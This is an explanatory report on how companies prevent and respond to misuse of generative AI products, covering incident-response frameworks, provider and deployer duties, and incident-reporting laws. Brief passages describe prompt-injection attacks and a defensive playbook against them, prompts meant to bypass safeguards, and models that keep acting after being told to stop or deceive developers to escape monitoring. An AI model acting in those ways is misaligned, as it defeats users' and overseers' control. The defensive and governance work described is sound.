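# Playbooks for Preventing and Responding to Misuse of Generative AI Products

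## What a misuse playbook is and how a generative AI service works

A misuse playbook is an organisation's written plan for dealing with foreseeable harmful uses of its generative AI product. Generative AI products make text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a user's request, and some people use them to defraud, harass or injure others, or to harm themselves. For each harmful use, the plan sets out how to prevent it, which signals would reveal it, who decides what to do, which features or accounts to shut off, whom to tell and how to help the people harmed.

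Computer security teams already work from plans of this kind. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a playbook as a format for procedures that gives people "actionable steps or tasks" for a particular situation. The guidance notes that no organisation can write detailed procedures for everything, and suggests covering the most common types of incident. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for a collection of guidelines, case studies and references on ethical problems in AI. It is written for researchers and engineers making design choices, rather than for on-call staff handling a complaint.

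### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that runs on the company's own model, and a user asks it for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank.

The first part of a generative AI service is the user account, which lets the company warn a user, limit or close the account, and link the user's requests over time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice for firms that build on OpenAI's models, recommends that users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further.

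The prompt is everything the model will receive: the user's request, any files, the earlier conversation and the company's own instructions. Before reaching the model, it usually goes through an input check, often a classifier, which is a program that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. If the score is too high, the company can refuse the request before the model receives it. The bank message may well get through, because banks write such messages themselves, and so do trainers who teach staff to recognise fraud.

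The model then produces its answer piece by piece, or declines, since developers train models to refuse some requests. A second classifier can check the output, but many products show text while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late for the part already on the screen. For users it suspects of breaking its policies, OpenAI may hold the text back while it runs further checks. The user sees the text only if it passes, so an innocent user waits a little longer.

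After delivering the message to the user, the company can't see what happens to it unless the product itself does the sending. The user might delete it, paste it into a training slide or send it to thousands of phones. If the user sends it to those phones, the company will hear about it only from victims, banks, police or journalists.

A company can run slower and more thorough checks on its log, the record of prompts, outputs and classifier scores. Microsoft, which hosts models for other companies, filters prompts and outputs in real time and separately monitors for recurring patterns of abuse. When the monitoring finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, by AI models by default and by people where necessary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes similar layers across providers: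 fast classifiers during the conversation, heavier analysis of flagged exchanges, and periodic review of the logs in bulk.

### When one company builds on another's model

Many products run on a model that another organisation, the provider, develops and supplies. The deployer offers or uses a product built on that model. If the writing assistant belongs to a small firm that rents its model, the request for the bank message passes through both the firm and the provider, and each sees only part of what happens.

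| Point in the path | Deployer (runs the writing assistant) | Provider (runs the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Knows the user's sign-up details and history; can warn, limit or close the account | Knows the deployer; knows the user only as a code, if the deployer sends one |
| Prompt | Can read and block it before it leaves | Can classify and refuse it |
| Model | Chooses the model and writes its instructions | Trains the model; can change or withdraw it |
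| Output | Can filter it before display | Can filter, delay or stop it |
| After delivery | Hears from its users and perhaps from victims | Hears mostly from deployers and outsiders |
| Log | Keeps what it has chosen to record | Keeps content for a limited time, or under some contracts not at all |

Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can correlate events across its customers and so may detect malicious activity sooner than any one of them. But the provider cannot easily tell one user of the writing assistant from another. OpenAI therefore asks deployers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code made by scrambling the user's email address or internal ID, which lets OpenAI block a single user. Without the code, OpenAI's response may affect every user. A deployer whose traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests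 continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

Any deployer's plan should account for two details of that arrangement. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block has no simple remedy, and the deployer is responsible for stopping a blocked user from opening a new account. OpenAI documents these blocks for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so the bank message would probably not trigger one and the deployer would have to catch it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise advises deployers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules.

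The two companies also have to agree on record-keeping. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's standard period is also 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but Anthropic keeps content that its classifiers flag as a violation for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If an investigator receives a complaint about an unflagged message six weeks after it was sent, the provider will probably no longer have a record of it.

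Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no content. Under such contracts, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for its users' compliance and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. Checks still run on each request, but they examine it separately from the others, so they can miss misuse that shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. For that reason, since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers whose content it previously did not keep.

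OpenAI identified much the same problem but chose a different remedy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which automated checks look across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI retains those for manual review in every case. A provider's investigator may therefore know that something is wrong but be unable to read the text that triggered the alert. Only the deployer can read it, so the deployer has to be ready to follow up.

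### Foreseeable misuse

In the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

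Neither part of the definition requires malice. A parent who asks a homework chatbot about a medicine dose is using it outside its intended purpose in a predictable way, and so is the fraudster. The misuse need not have happened before, as long as someone with ordinary knowledge of how people behave could expect it. "Intended purpose" is harder to apply. Under the Act, it depends on the provider's own instructions, marketing and technical documents, which works well for a tool with one job. But a general assistant sold as help with almost anything has few uses plainly outside its purpose, so the company has to draw the line itself in its rules for users.

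The Act divides roles differently from everyday usage. Under the Act, a firm that puts its own name on a product built on another company's model is a "downstream provider", and a "deployer" is the organization that uses the finished system in its work. For planning, the everyday distinction between whoever runs the model and whoever runs the product is more useful, because it reflects what each party can see and stop.

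Three other kinds of trouble resemble misuse and call for different responses:

- **Malfunction.** A user asks for a reminder about a dental appointment and the assistant inserts a false payment link. The user did nothing wrong, and there is no one to suspend.
- **Attacks on the organisation's own systems.** Someone steals the customer database. The definition of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues use does stretch to violations of "acceptable use policies", so on paper the fraudulent bank message might qualify. Their examples, though, all involve an attacker who floods, breaks into or hijacks a computer system. The author of the bank message logged in properly and used software that worked as designed.
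- **A model that acts harmfully unprompted.** OpenAI's example is a system that carries on with a task after the user has told it to stop. The remedy lies in the model and its permissions, and warning the user achieves nothing.

In practice, misuse overlaps with other kinds of incident. A prompt written to bypass a safeguard is both an attack on the safeguard and a step towards misuse, and a fraudster may be using a stolen account. The people who receive the first report often won't know which kind of incident they are dealing with, so the playbook's first steps need to suit every kind.

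In ordinary use, an incident is an event in which use of the product caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. The bank message is a near miss if the output check stops it and an incident if a pensioner loses her savings to it. Official definitions vary. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's category of "serious incident" requires harm to have occurred.

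### The stages of incident response

NIST's older guidance described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Separating containment from recovery gives five stages, which the bank message can illustrate.

1. **Prepare.** The company writes the playbook, decides who may suspend an account at a weekend, and checks that its logs hold what an investigator would need.
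2. **Detect and analyse.** A bank complains, or a monitor notices one account asking for hundreds of similar messages. Staff work out how many messages and accounts are involved.
3. **Contain.** They suspend the accounts and block the pattern of request, to stop further harm before anyone has established the cause.
4. **Recover.** They repair the filter, restore whatever they had switched off, and help the people harmed.
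5. **Review.** They establish what they missed and change the plan.

Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle in 2025. They explain that it suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to hold back the lessons until recovery ends.

Generative AI makes every stage harder. A security team normally confirms a repair by replaying the failure, which works only if the same input produces the same result. Microsoft points out in a post on its own practice that a model may give a harmful answer today and a harmless one to the identical prompt tomorrow. One clean test therefore proves little, and the team has to try many variations and keep watching for some time after the repair. It may also never trace the behaviour to a single defect, because training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved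 documents and the user's own words can combine to produce it.

Harm also depends on what an output means and who receives it. Bad medical guidance is far worse than a bad trivia answer, though the technical failure might be the same. Security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether information was kept secret, intact and available. Microsoft warns that without new categories, an incident involving dangerous instructions gets filed under "other", where nobody can judge its urgency.

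A gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before any reviewer sees the first, according to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*. Automated monitors may not catch the problem either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so the figure is only a loose guide to misuse, but it is a good reason to assign staff to read complaints.

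Microsoft recommends making repairs in stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs, turns on filters or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it uses automated analysis to extend those measures to related variants, and over the following days or weeks it corrects the classifier or the model. Lists of blocked phrases are a stopgap, because adversaries reword their prompts. Microsoft also asks companies to plan rest and rotation for staff who must read disturbing material. The advice draws on experience and seems sensible, but Microsoft publishes no figures to show that companies that follow it contain incidents faster.

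### Policy, safeguard and playbook

A usage policy states what users may not do, such as impersonate a bank to deceive people. A safeguard is anything that prevents or hinders a forbidden act, such as training the model to refuse, a classifier, an identity check, or an hourly message limit. Anthropic enforces its usage policy with human review and classifiers that look for particular violations in real time. A playbook sets out what staff do about a particular misuse, including which safeguards to put in place, who reads the alerts, how much evidence justifies a suspension, and who calls the bank.

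A company can have the policy and the safeguard and still be unable to stop misuse. If the classifier flags forty messages on a Saturday and nobody on duty has authority to close the account, all forty still go out. Security guidance also uses "policy" for an internal document, which causes some confusion. The incident response policy that Nelson and colleagues describe sets out, among other things, which roles may shut down technology. A company needs to decide this before its playbook can assign anyone a task.

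### Kinds of evidence

Frameworks and laws show what experts recommend and regulators require, but they are weak evidence that a measure works, because the people who write them seldom test it. Studies of anticipation, in which teams try to list a product's possible misuses before launch, can show whether a method produces more or better scenarios. Whether those scenarios help prevent harm is a separate question that is harder to study.

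Incident databases and company reports show that a misuse has happened and often how, but they are poor sources for measuring how common misuse is. The databases rely heavily on press coverage and public submissions and use different definitions, and companies choose which cases to publish. A rise in recorded cases may reflect more misuse or more press coverage.

Controlled tests come closest to measuring how well monitors work. The researchers know in advance which prompts are harmful, so they can calculate how many of them a monitor catches and how often it flags harmless ones. But the test prompts may not resemble real traffic, and real adversaries adapt. Reports from live services cover real traffic, but the company can check only what it flagged or sampled and has no full list of what it missed.

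Finally, individual cases provide details that statistics leave out, including what staff saw, when they saw it, who made the decision and what they did next. One well-documented case can reveal a gap that a playbook should close, but it can't show how many other companies have the same gap.

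## Published response frameworks and incident-reporting laws

A company writing a misuse playbook can draw on several published guides to AI incidents. Security specialists wrote most of them, adapting the stages of ordinary incident response to systems that behave less predictably. The guides provide a usable structure, but they have much less advice for cases where the software works properly and someone uses it to harm another person.

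### What the guides ask a company to prepare

In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early plan for companies that develop the most capable models. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes its four stages. In the first, preparation, the company works out how people might abuse the model and chooses "triggers", conditions that signal a possible incident, such as an odd pattern of use or an outside report of misuse. The playbook lists staff roles and whom to contact when a trigger occurs. In the second stage, the company monitors the model and ranks incidents by impact and urgency. In the third, staff analyse the incident and carry out the playbook, working with government agencies if the case is severe. In the fourth, they fix the cause, test the model again and write up the incident.

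Under the plan, the company can choose from several restrictions. It can block particular users or, more drastically, admit only people it has vetted. It can also limit how often anyone may query the model, disable a capability, prohibit certain uses or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. If one account is producing the fraudulent bank messages, suspending it may be enough. If the fraudster is using dozens of accounts that staff can't yet identify, limiting requests gives staff more time to find them but also restricts other users. Few of these options remain once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download.

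IAPS treated abusive users as a normal case, though it focused more on catastrophes than on everyday fraud. The example in the Tech Policy Press article is a hostile group that uses a model to help attack essential services.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, is written for security staff without deep knowledge of AI. It assumes that the company already has an ordinary response plan, and asks it to list its AI systems, assess their risks, assign responsibilities and agree response times. The warning signs are technical: a sudden drop in accuracy, a change in behaviour after retraining, an altered model file, or a burst of queries designed to copy the model.

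The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project under the standards body OASIS Open. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is the most explicit of the guides about who does what. Its sample table separates the person accountable for a decision from the people who carry it out. An incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while AI engineers do the work for both. Legal staff are accountable for external statements, which communications staff prepare. Under the framework, each playbook entry should have six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, repair and recovery procedures, and a communication plan with pre-approved templates.

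The three-step repair schedule described earlier comes from Microsoft's readiness pattern, which also specifies conditions for entering and leaving each step, a named owner and triggers for escalation. Any company can apply the pattern's test to itself by checking whether staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. Microsoft is unusually open about the pattern's drawbacks. Logs detailed enough for an investigation may conflict with privacy settings, and extra categories of harm slow down the first assessment unless staff have practised using them.

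Two NIST documents can help a company decide which misuses need a playbook and which safeguards to consider. The generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, lists risks and suggested actions for managing them. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST AI 800-1, is non-binding guidance for developers of models capable enough to cause serious harm if misused. Neither document contains playbook entries that an on-call employee could follow, so the company has to write its own.

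| Guide | What triggers action | Who is responsible | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS plan | Conditions chosen in advance, including outside reports of misuse | People named in the company's playbook | Trigger, roles, contacts and a choice of restrictions |
| OWASP | Signs that someone has tampered with a model, its data or its software | Security team, with added AI roles | Type of attack, detection, containment and recovery, review |
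| CoSAI | Monitoring alerts, staff reports, user complaints, supplier alerts | Incident commander decides; engineers act | The six parts listed above |
| Microsoft | Unusual outputs, shifts in classifier scores, jumps in user reports | A named owner for each step | Conditions for starting and stopping, escalation triggers, a decision tree for containment |

All of the frameworks recommend that the company decide in advance who has authority, limit the damage before it fully understands the cause, and learn from the event afterwards. OWASP and CoSAI both build on NIST's cybersecurity guidance, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the advice works.

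CoSAI wants responders to copy the evidence before they contain an incident, while Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation. When a user misuses the product, the company can mostly avoid this choice if its suspension tool also preserves the account's logs. Otherwise, someone in a hurry may delete a fraudster's account along with the record of what the fraudster made.

The guides give less detail on how companies should divide the work. CoSAI makes providers responsible for a robust model, safety training, secure infrastructure and standard safeguards. Its "consumers", which include deployers, manage prompts, filter content within their application, monitor compliance and detect incidents. Under that division, the small firm behind the writing assistant has to notice the bank messages. This is a reasonable default, since the firm knows its users. But if the fraudster uses five different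 products built on the same model, only the provider can see the pattern, and there has to be an existing agreement that it will pass on a warning. CoSAI leaves such duties to contracts.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) also counts at least four natural owners of an AI incident inside a company: the security operations centre, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. It warns that nobody responds if they haven't agreed in advance who is responsible. It adds that when an investigator pastes hostile prompts into a leading model for analysis, the model's safeguards may block the request, so the company needs an approved alternative ready.

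### A sample playbook, step by step

CoSAI's library holds six sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that represents a response as a chain of linked steps that people or software can carry out. One playbook deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, hoping that the model will follow them.

1. A program scans users' prompts, the documents that the system has retrieved and the settings of any AI agent, looking for known attack templates.
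2. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds one, the next step is to establish where the planted text came from.
4. The action depends on the source. For a user's own prompt, the system suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompt history. For a retrieved web page, it filters or removes the page. For an agent's settings, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
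5. In all three cases, the system alerts the security operations centre and attaches a trace of events.
6. It records the incident in a central register and stops.

The branching in the fourth step is the best part of the design. Suspending a user whose assistant read a malicious web page would punish the victim. Many misuse playbooks need the same branching, because an account that sends fraudulent messages may belong to the fraudster or to someone whose password the fraudster stole.

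The playbook also has no step for restoring a user's session if the human review finds them innocent. It sets no severity level, although under the framework every entry should have one, and it has no communication plan. It uses a "decision" step that isn't in the framework's list of CACAO step types, so a company should treat the playbook as an outline rather than load it into its software.

The playbook ends at the second step for the bank message. The user asked for it in plain language, without hidden instructions or tricks, so the scan finds no attack template, and the fraudster receives the text.

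### Attacks on the system and harm to other people

That result is typical of the security guides. CoSAI lists phishing, deepfakes and AI-written malware among possible incidents, but five of its six sample playbooks concern malicious text or data fed into an AI system, and the sixth concerns stolen cloud credentials. All five of its case studies are also attacks. OWASP's definition of an AI incident explicitly includes misuse and the spread of misinformation, but the three chapters of event-specific advice in its guide cover attacks on AI systems, on supply chains and on outside model providers. The guide opens with five cases, including an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy and Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that internet trolls taught to post hateful messages in 2016. Tay is the closest to misuse, but none of the five involves a user who takes an output away and harms someone with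 it.

The severity scoring has the same slant. As Meghnagi and colleagues summarise it, OWASP's guide rates an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on five scales: AI system performance, data integrity and confidentiality, service availability, reputation and finance, and repair effort. The incident's overall score is the highest of the five.

Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to the bank message. The writing assistant performed as designed, no data leaked, the service stayed up, and closing one account took a minute, so the incident would rate 1 on four of the scales. The fifth presumably covers the company's own reputation and finances, so that rating would depend largely on whether a newspaper ran the story. The same loss could therefore rate as low or critical depending on publicity. A company that adopts this matrix should add a scale for harm to people outside the company. Microsoft's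 pattern comes closer to what is needed because it accounts for who is affected and in what setting, and includes a category for misuse through ordinary language.

Meghnagi and colleagues narrow the subject further by counting an event as an AI security incident only when an AI-specific attack exposes, corrupts or disables the system itself or connected data and tools. This definition excludes the bank message. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise begins its response concept with malfunctions that could threaten an organisation's survival.

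CoSAI and OWASP are mostly open about the scope of their guides. CoSAI aims to help defenders limit the exploitation of AI systems, and OWASP wrote for security teams. Such a guide is not enough as a company's whole plan, because harm that users do to other people usually falls to trust and safety, a different profession with different methods. *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides by Kumakaw, a manager in Google's trust and safety department, uses "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, as one of its two example incidents. Its advice is largely about coordination: one person owns the response, sets priorities according to the risks, and connects teams working on separate pieces.

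A misuse playbook needs both security staff and trust and safety staff. Security staff know how to preserve logs and shut systems off safely. Trust and safety staff have more experience judging whether a user meant harm and hearing from victims who have never had an account with the company.

### Tests of the frameworks

This advice has had very little testing. A panel of experts produced OWASP's guide and a working group produced CoSAI's, and both are based on professional judgement.

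The fullest published test of a playbook is by Tuscano and Disso, in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They used design science, a method in which researchers build a practical tool and then evaluate it. They identified six recurring types of security incident, from manipulated models and stolen data to cascades of misinformation, and wrote a structured playbook in line with NIST's guidance and two catalogues of attacks. They then tried the playbook in simulated scenarios and asked AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology firms to review it.

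They report a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between raters. Kappa measures how often people reach the same judgement, after allowing for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters sorting incidents at random into six equally common types would agree one time in six, so a kappa of 0.88 would correspond to agreement in about 90% of cases, which is high. The playbook also scored 86.4 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 on which an average product gets about 68. Incidents in the scenarios took less time to resolve with the playbook than with baseline procedures.

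These results are encouraging, and stronger than the evidence for the other guides. They show that specialists found the playbook clear and could apply it consistently. It is still unknown whether the playbook reduces harm in a live service. A simulation has a known starting point and cooperative participants, and the researchers who built the playbook also ran the evaluation. The reviewers were security practitioners, so we can infer little from their scores about how a support agent would handle a frightened caller. Comparing real companies with and without such a playbook would provide much stronger evidence, but this would be hard because companies rarely disclose their incidents in comparable form.

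People in the field still seemed to regard the work as unfinished nearly a year after OWASP and CoSAI published their playbooks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which areas of AI security most needed progress. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. These rankings, too, are opinions about security incidents and don't measure what playbooks achieve.

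### Duties to report to the authorities

The guides are voluntary, but as of early December 2026, a few laws require some AI companies to report certain incidents by set deadlines. A playbook has to include those deadlines where they apply.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not postponed by name, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
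| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

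As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, only providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents to a national market surveillance authority. High-risk systems are those used in eight listed areas, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. A general writing assistant does not normally fall into either group.

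According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms that already report computer failures under a separate EU law need to file an additional AI Act report only when the incident involves fundamental rights, such as a discriminatory loan refusal.

It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone today. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice opening a consultation on draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start of the duty. A later amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for products. Article 73 is in another chapter, and the postponement doesn't mention it. Read literally, the amended Act has imposed the reporting duty since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems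 are high-risk do not apply yet. In practice, the duty probably has little to apply to until December 2027. A provider that expects its system to fall into one of the eight areas would be wise to take legal advice before relying on that reading.

The delay also postpones Article 26 of the Act, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately. For now, a provider that wants prompt notice from its deployers has to require it in its contracts.

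The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as AI systems built into very large online platforms. Providers of high-risk systems in those groups will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Two companies with similar high-risk products may therefore have to report to different bodies, depending on whether they built the underlying model or use another company's, so the playbook should name the correct body.

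Article 55 applies to models regardless of how they are used. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that few developers besides the largest have crossed. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The 2026 amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Of the four duties, this one has the best chance of covering ordinary misuse, since "indirectly" could include a death that followed from a user's request. Regulators still have to settle how direct the link must be.

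California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

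Only the last item on the list can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it concerns the model's conduct, with no abusive user involved. The list doesn't include near misses in which a filter stopped a user at the last moment.

New York follows California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from expert-level help with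 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

New York opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, developers will file a short incident report that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public will also be able to report incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's public records law will not cover the reports, so other companies can't count on learning from them. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, and a second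 New York bill would add independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Why most everyday misuse goes unreported

In the pensioner's case, the firm behind the writing assistant doesn't have to report under Article 73, because its product isn't high-risk. It didn't train a large model, so Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to it either. The model's provider may be subject to all three, but the theft of one person's savings is far below the thresholds in the two American laws. Even a fraud ring that stole more than $1 billion might not meet them if people directed the model throughout, since the definition requires the theft to happen without meaningful human oversight.

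A death that follows from a chatbot's advice is not necessarily a critical safety incident under the California and New York definitions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a relative, gets useful advice and kills that one person. The event doesn't qualify, because nobody stole the model's weights, the developer kept control of the model, and there was only one victim. SB 53's 24-hour deadline for an "imminent risk of death" applies only to events that already qualify, and it doesn't specify what a company should do about a threatening user.

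The American laws deal with disasters that frontier models might cause, and Article 73 deals with the safety of particular kinds of system. Everyday misuse tends to involve a general-purpose product, a human decision and a small number of victims, each of which makes it less likely to meet these laws' definitions. Data-breach laws rarely cover such misuse, because a fraudster can write a convincing message without stealing any data from the company. Separate laws on intimate images and companion chatbots cover some of the remaining harms, and some legislators have proposed a duty to warn the police of threats.

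A playbook therefore needs its own definition of an incident, broader than the legal ones. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is a good starting point, and OWASP's guide also prefers it to the alternatives. It covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as injury to a person, violations of human rights or damage to property. Because it includes "use", it covers harm from people who use the system to commit fraud, and it sets no minimum number of victims. It counts only harm that has happened, so a company that also wants to learn from the messages its filter blocked should log near misses separately.

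## Studies of how teams anticipate misuse before launch

A company can only write a playbook entry for a misuse its team has thought of. Many templates exist for anticipating misuse, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gives an overview of impact assessments from Microsoft and several research groups. There is less evidence on whether these templates help teams foresee what users will do.

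### From a product description to a ranked list

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) sets out a four-step routine from Microsoft: define the product's purpose, describe how people will use it, consider everyone it affects, and assess how it could harm them. A team writing a misuse playbook also has to ask who would abuse each feature, and then choose which of the resulting scenarios to plan for in full.

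Suppose the company adds voice cloning to its writing assistant. A user uploads a short recording, types some text and downloads audio of the text spoken in that voice. The likely users include podcasters and people who are losing their speech to illness. The feature also affects non-users: the owner of the voice, anyone who hears the audio, and banks that recognise customers by voice.

The team then examines each feature separately. The upload feature accepts any recording, so a user can copy a stranger's voice from a public video. Once users download the audio, the company can no longer see how they use it.

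Each scenario should name the abuser, the feature, the victim and the harm, because "voice fraud" alone is too vague to plan for. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt with the same guidance for a model. It gives "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer and a system that marks down CVs with non-English names as an example of a good one.

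Next, the team scores each scenario from 1 to 4 for severity, likelihood and reach (how many people one user could harm), then multiplies the three scores. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Reach | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster copies a teenager's voice from a public video and phones her grandmother for bail money | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | Full plan |
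| A campaigner sends voters a fake message from a candidate with the wrong polling day | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 | Full plan |
| A pupil fakes a recording of a teacher insulting the class | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Short entry |
| A violent ex-partner uses a mother's voice to persuade a school to release her child | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Full plan |
| A user makes a film star sing "Happy Birthday" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Usage policy only |

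The school scenario ranks near the bottom when the scores are multiplied because it harms one family at a time. The team therefore writes a full plan for any scenario that totals at least 20 or has the highest severity score.

Scoring is the weakest part of the process. Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom wrote the paper, rate the likelihood and severity of 989 possible harms, with three raters for each harm. The raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, when three of them rated the harm to a journalist's reputation from a faulty article summary on a four-point scale, they gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

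A difference between scores of 24 and 18 may therefore mean very little. It makes sense to have several people score the scenarios separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on most. Wang and colleagues suggest recruiting raters from the communities a product may affect. For voice cloning, a bank's fraud staff and a domestic abuse charity would probably know more than the engineers about how likely each scenario is.

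### Tools that suggest harms

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool that writes examples of harm from a short description of an AI system. A language model lists the people the system could affect, and the tool pairs them with errors the system could make. Each pairing becomes the start of a story, such as one about a job applicant the system has wrongly rejected. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then finish the sentence "you may be harmed because".

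In one study, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples of possible harms from five systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease. The researchers discarded only 7% as nonsense or not a harm. For a system that checks employees' messages for toxic language, the crowd and GPT-3 each came up with about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and their combined examples covered 19. The combined pool held about twice as many examples, so some of the gain may be due to quantity.

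Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine responsible-AI professionals, who found harms in the tool's output that they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether teams should use the tool from the start or only after thinking for themselves. They also noted that using the tool means reviewing harms instead of thinking them up, and that reviewing could be demanding.

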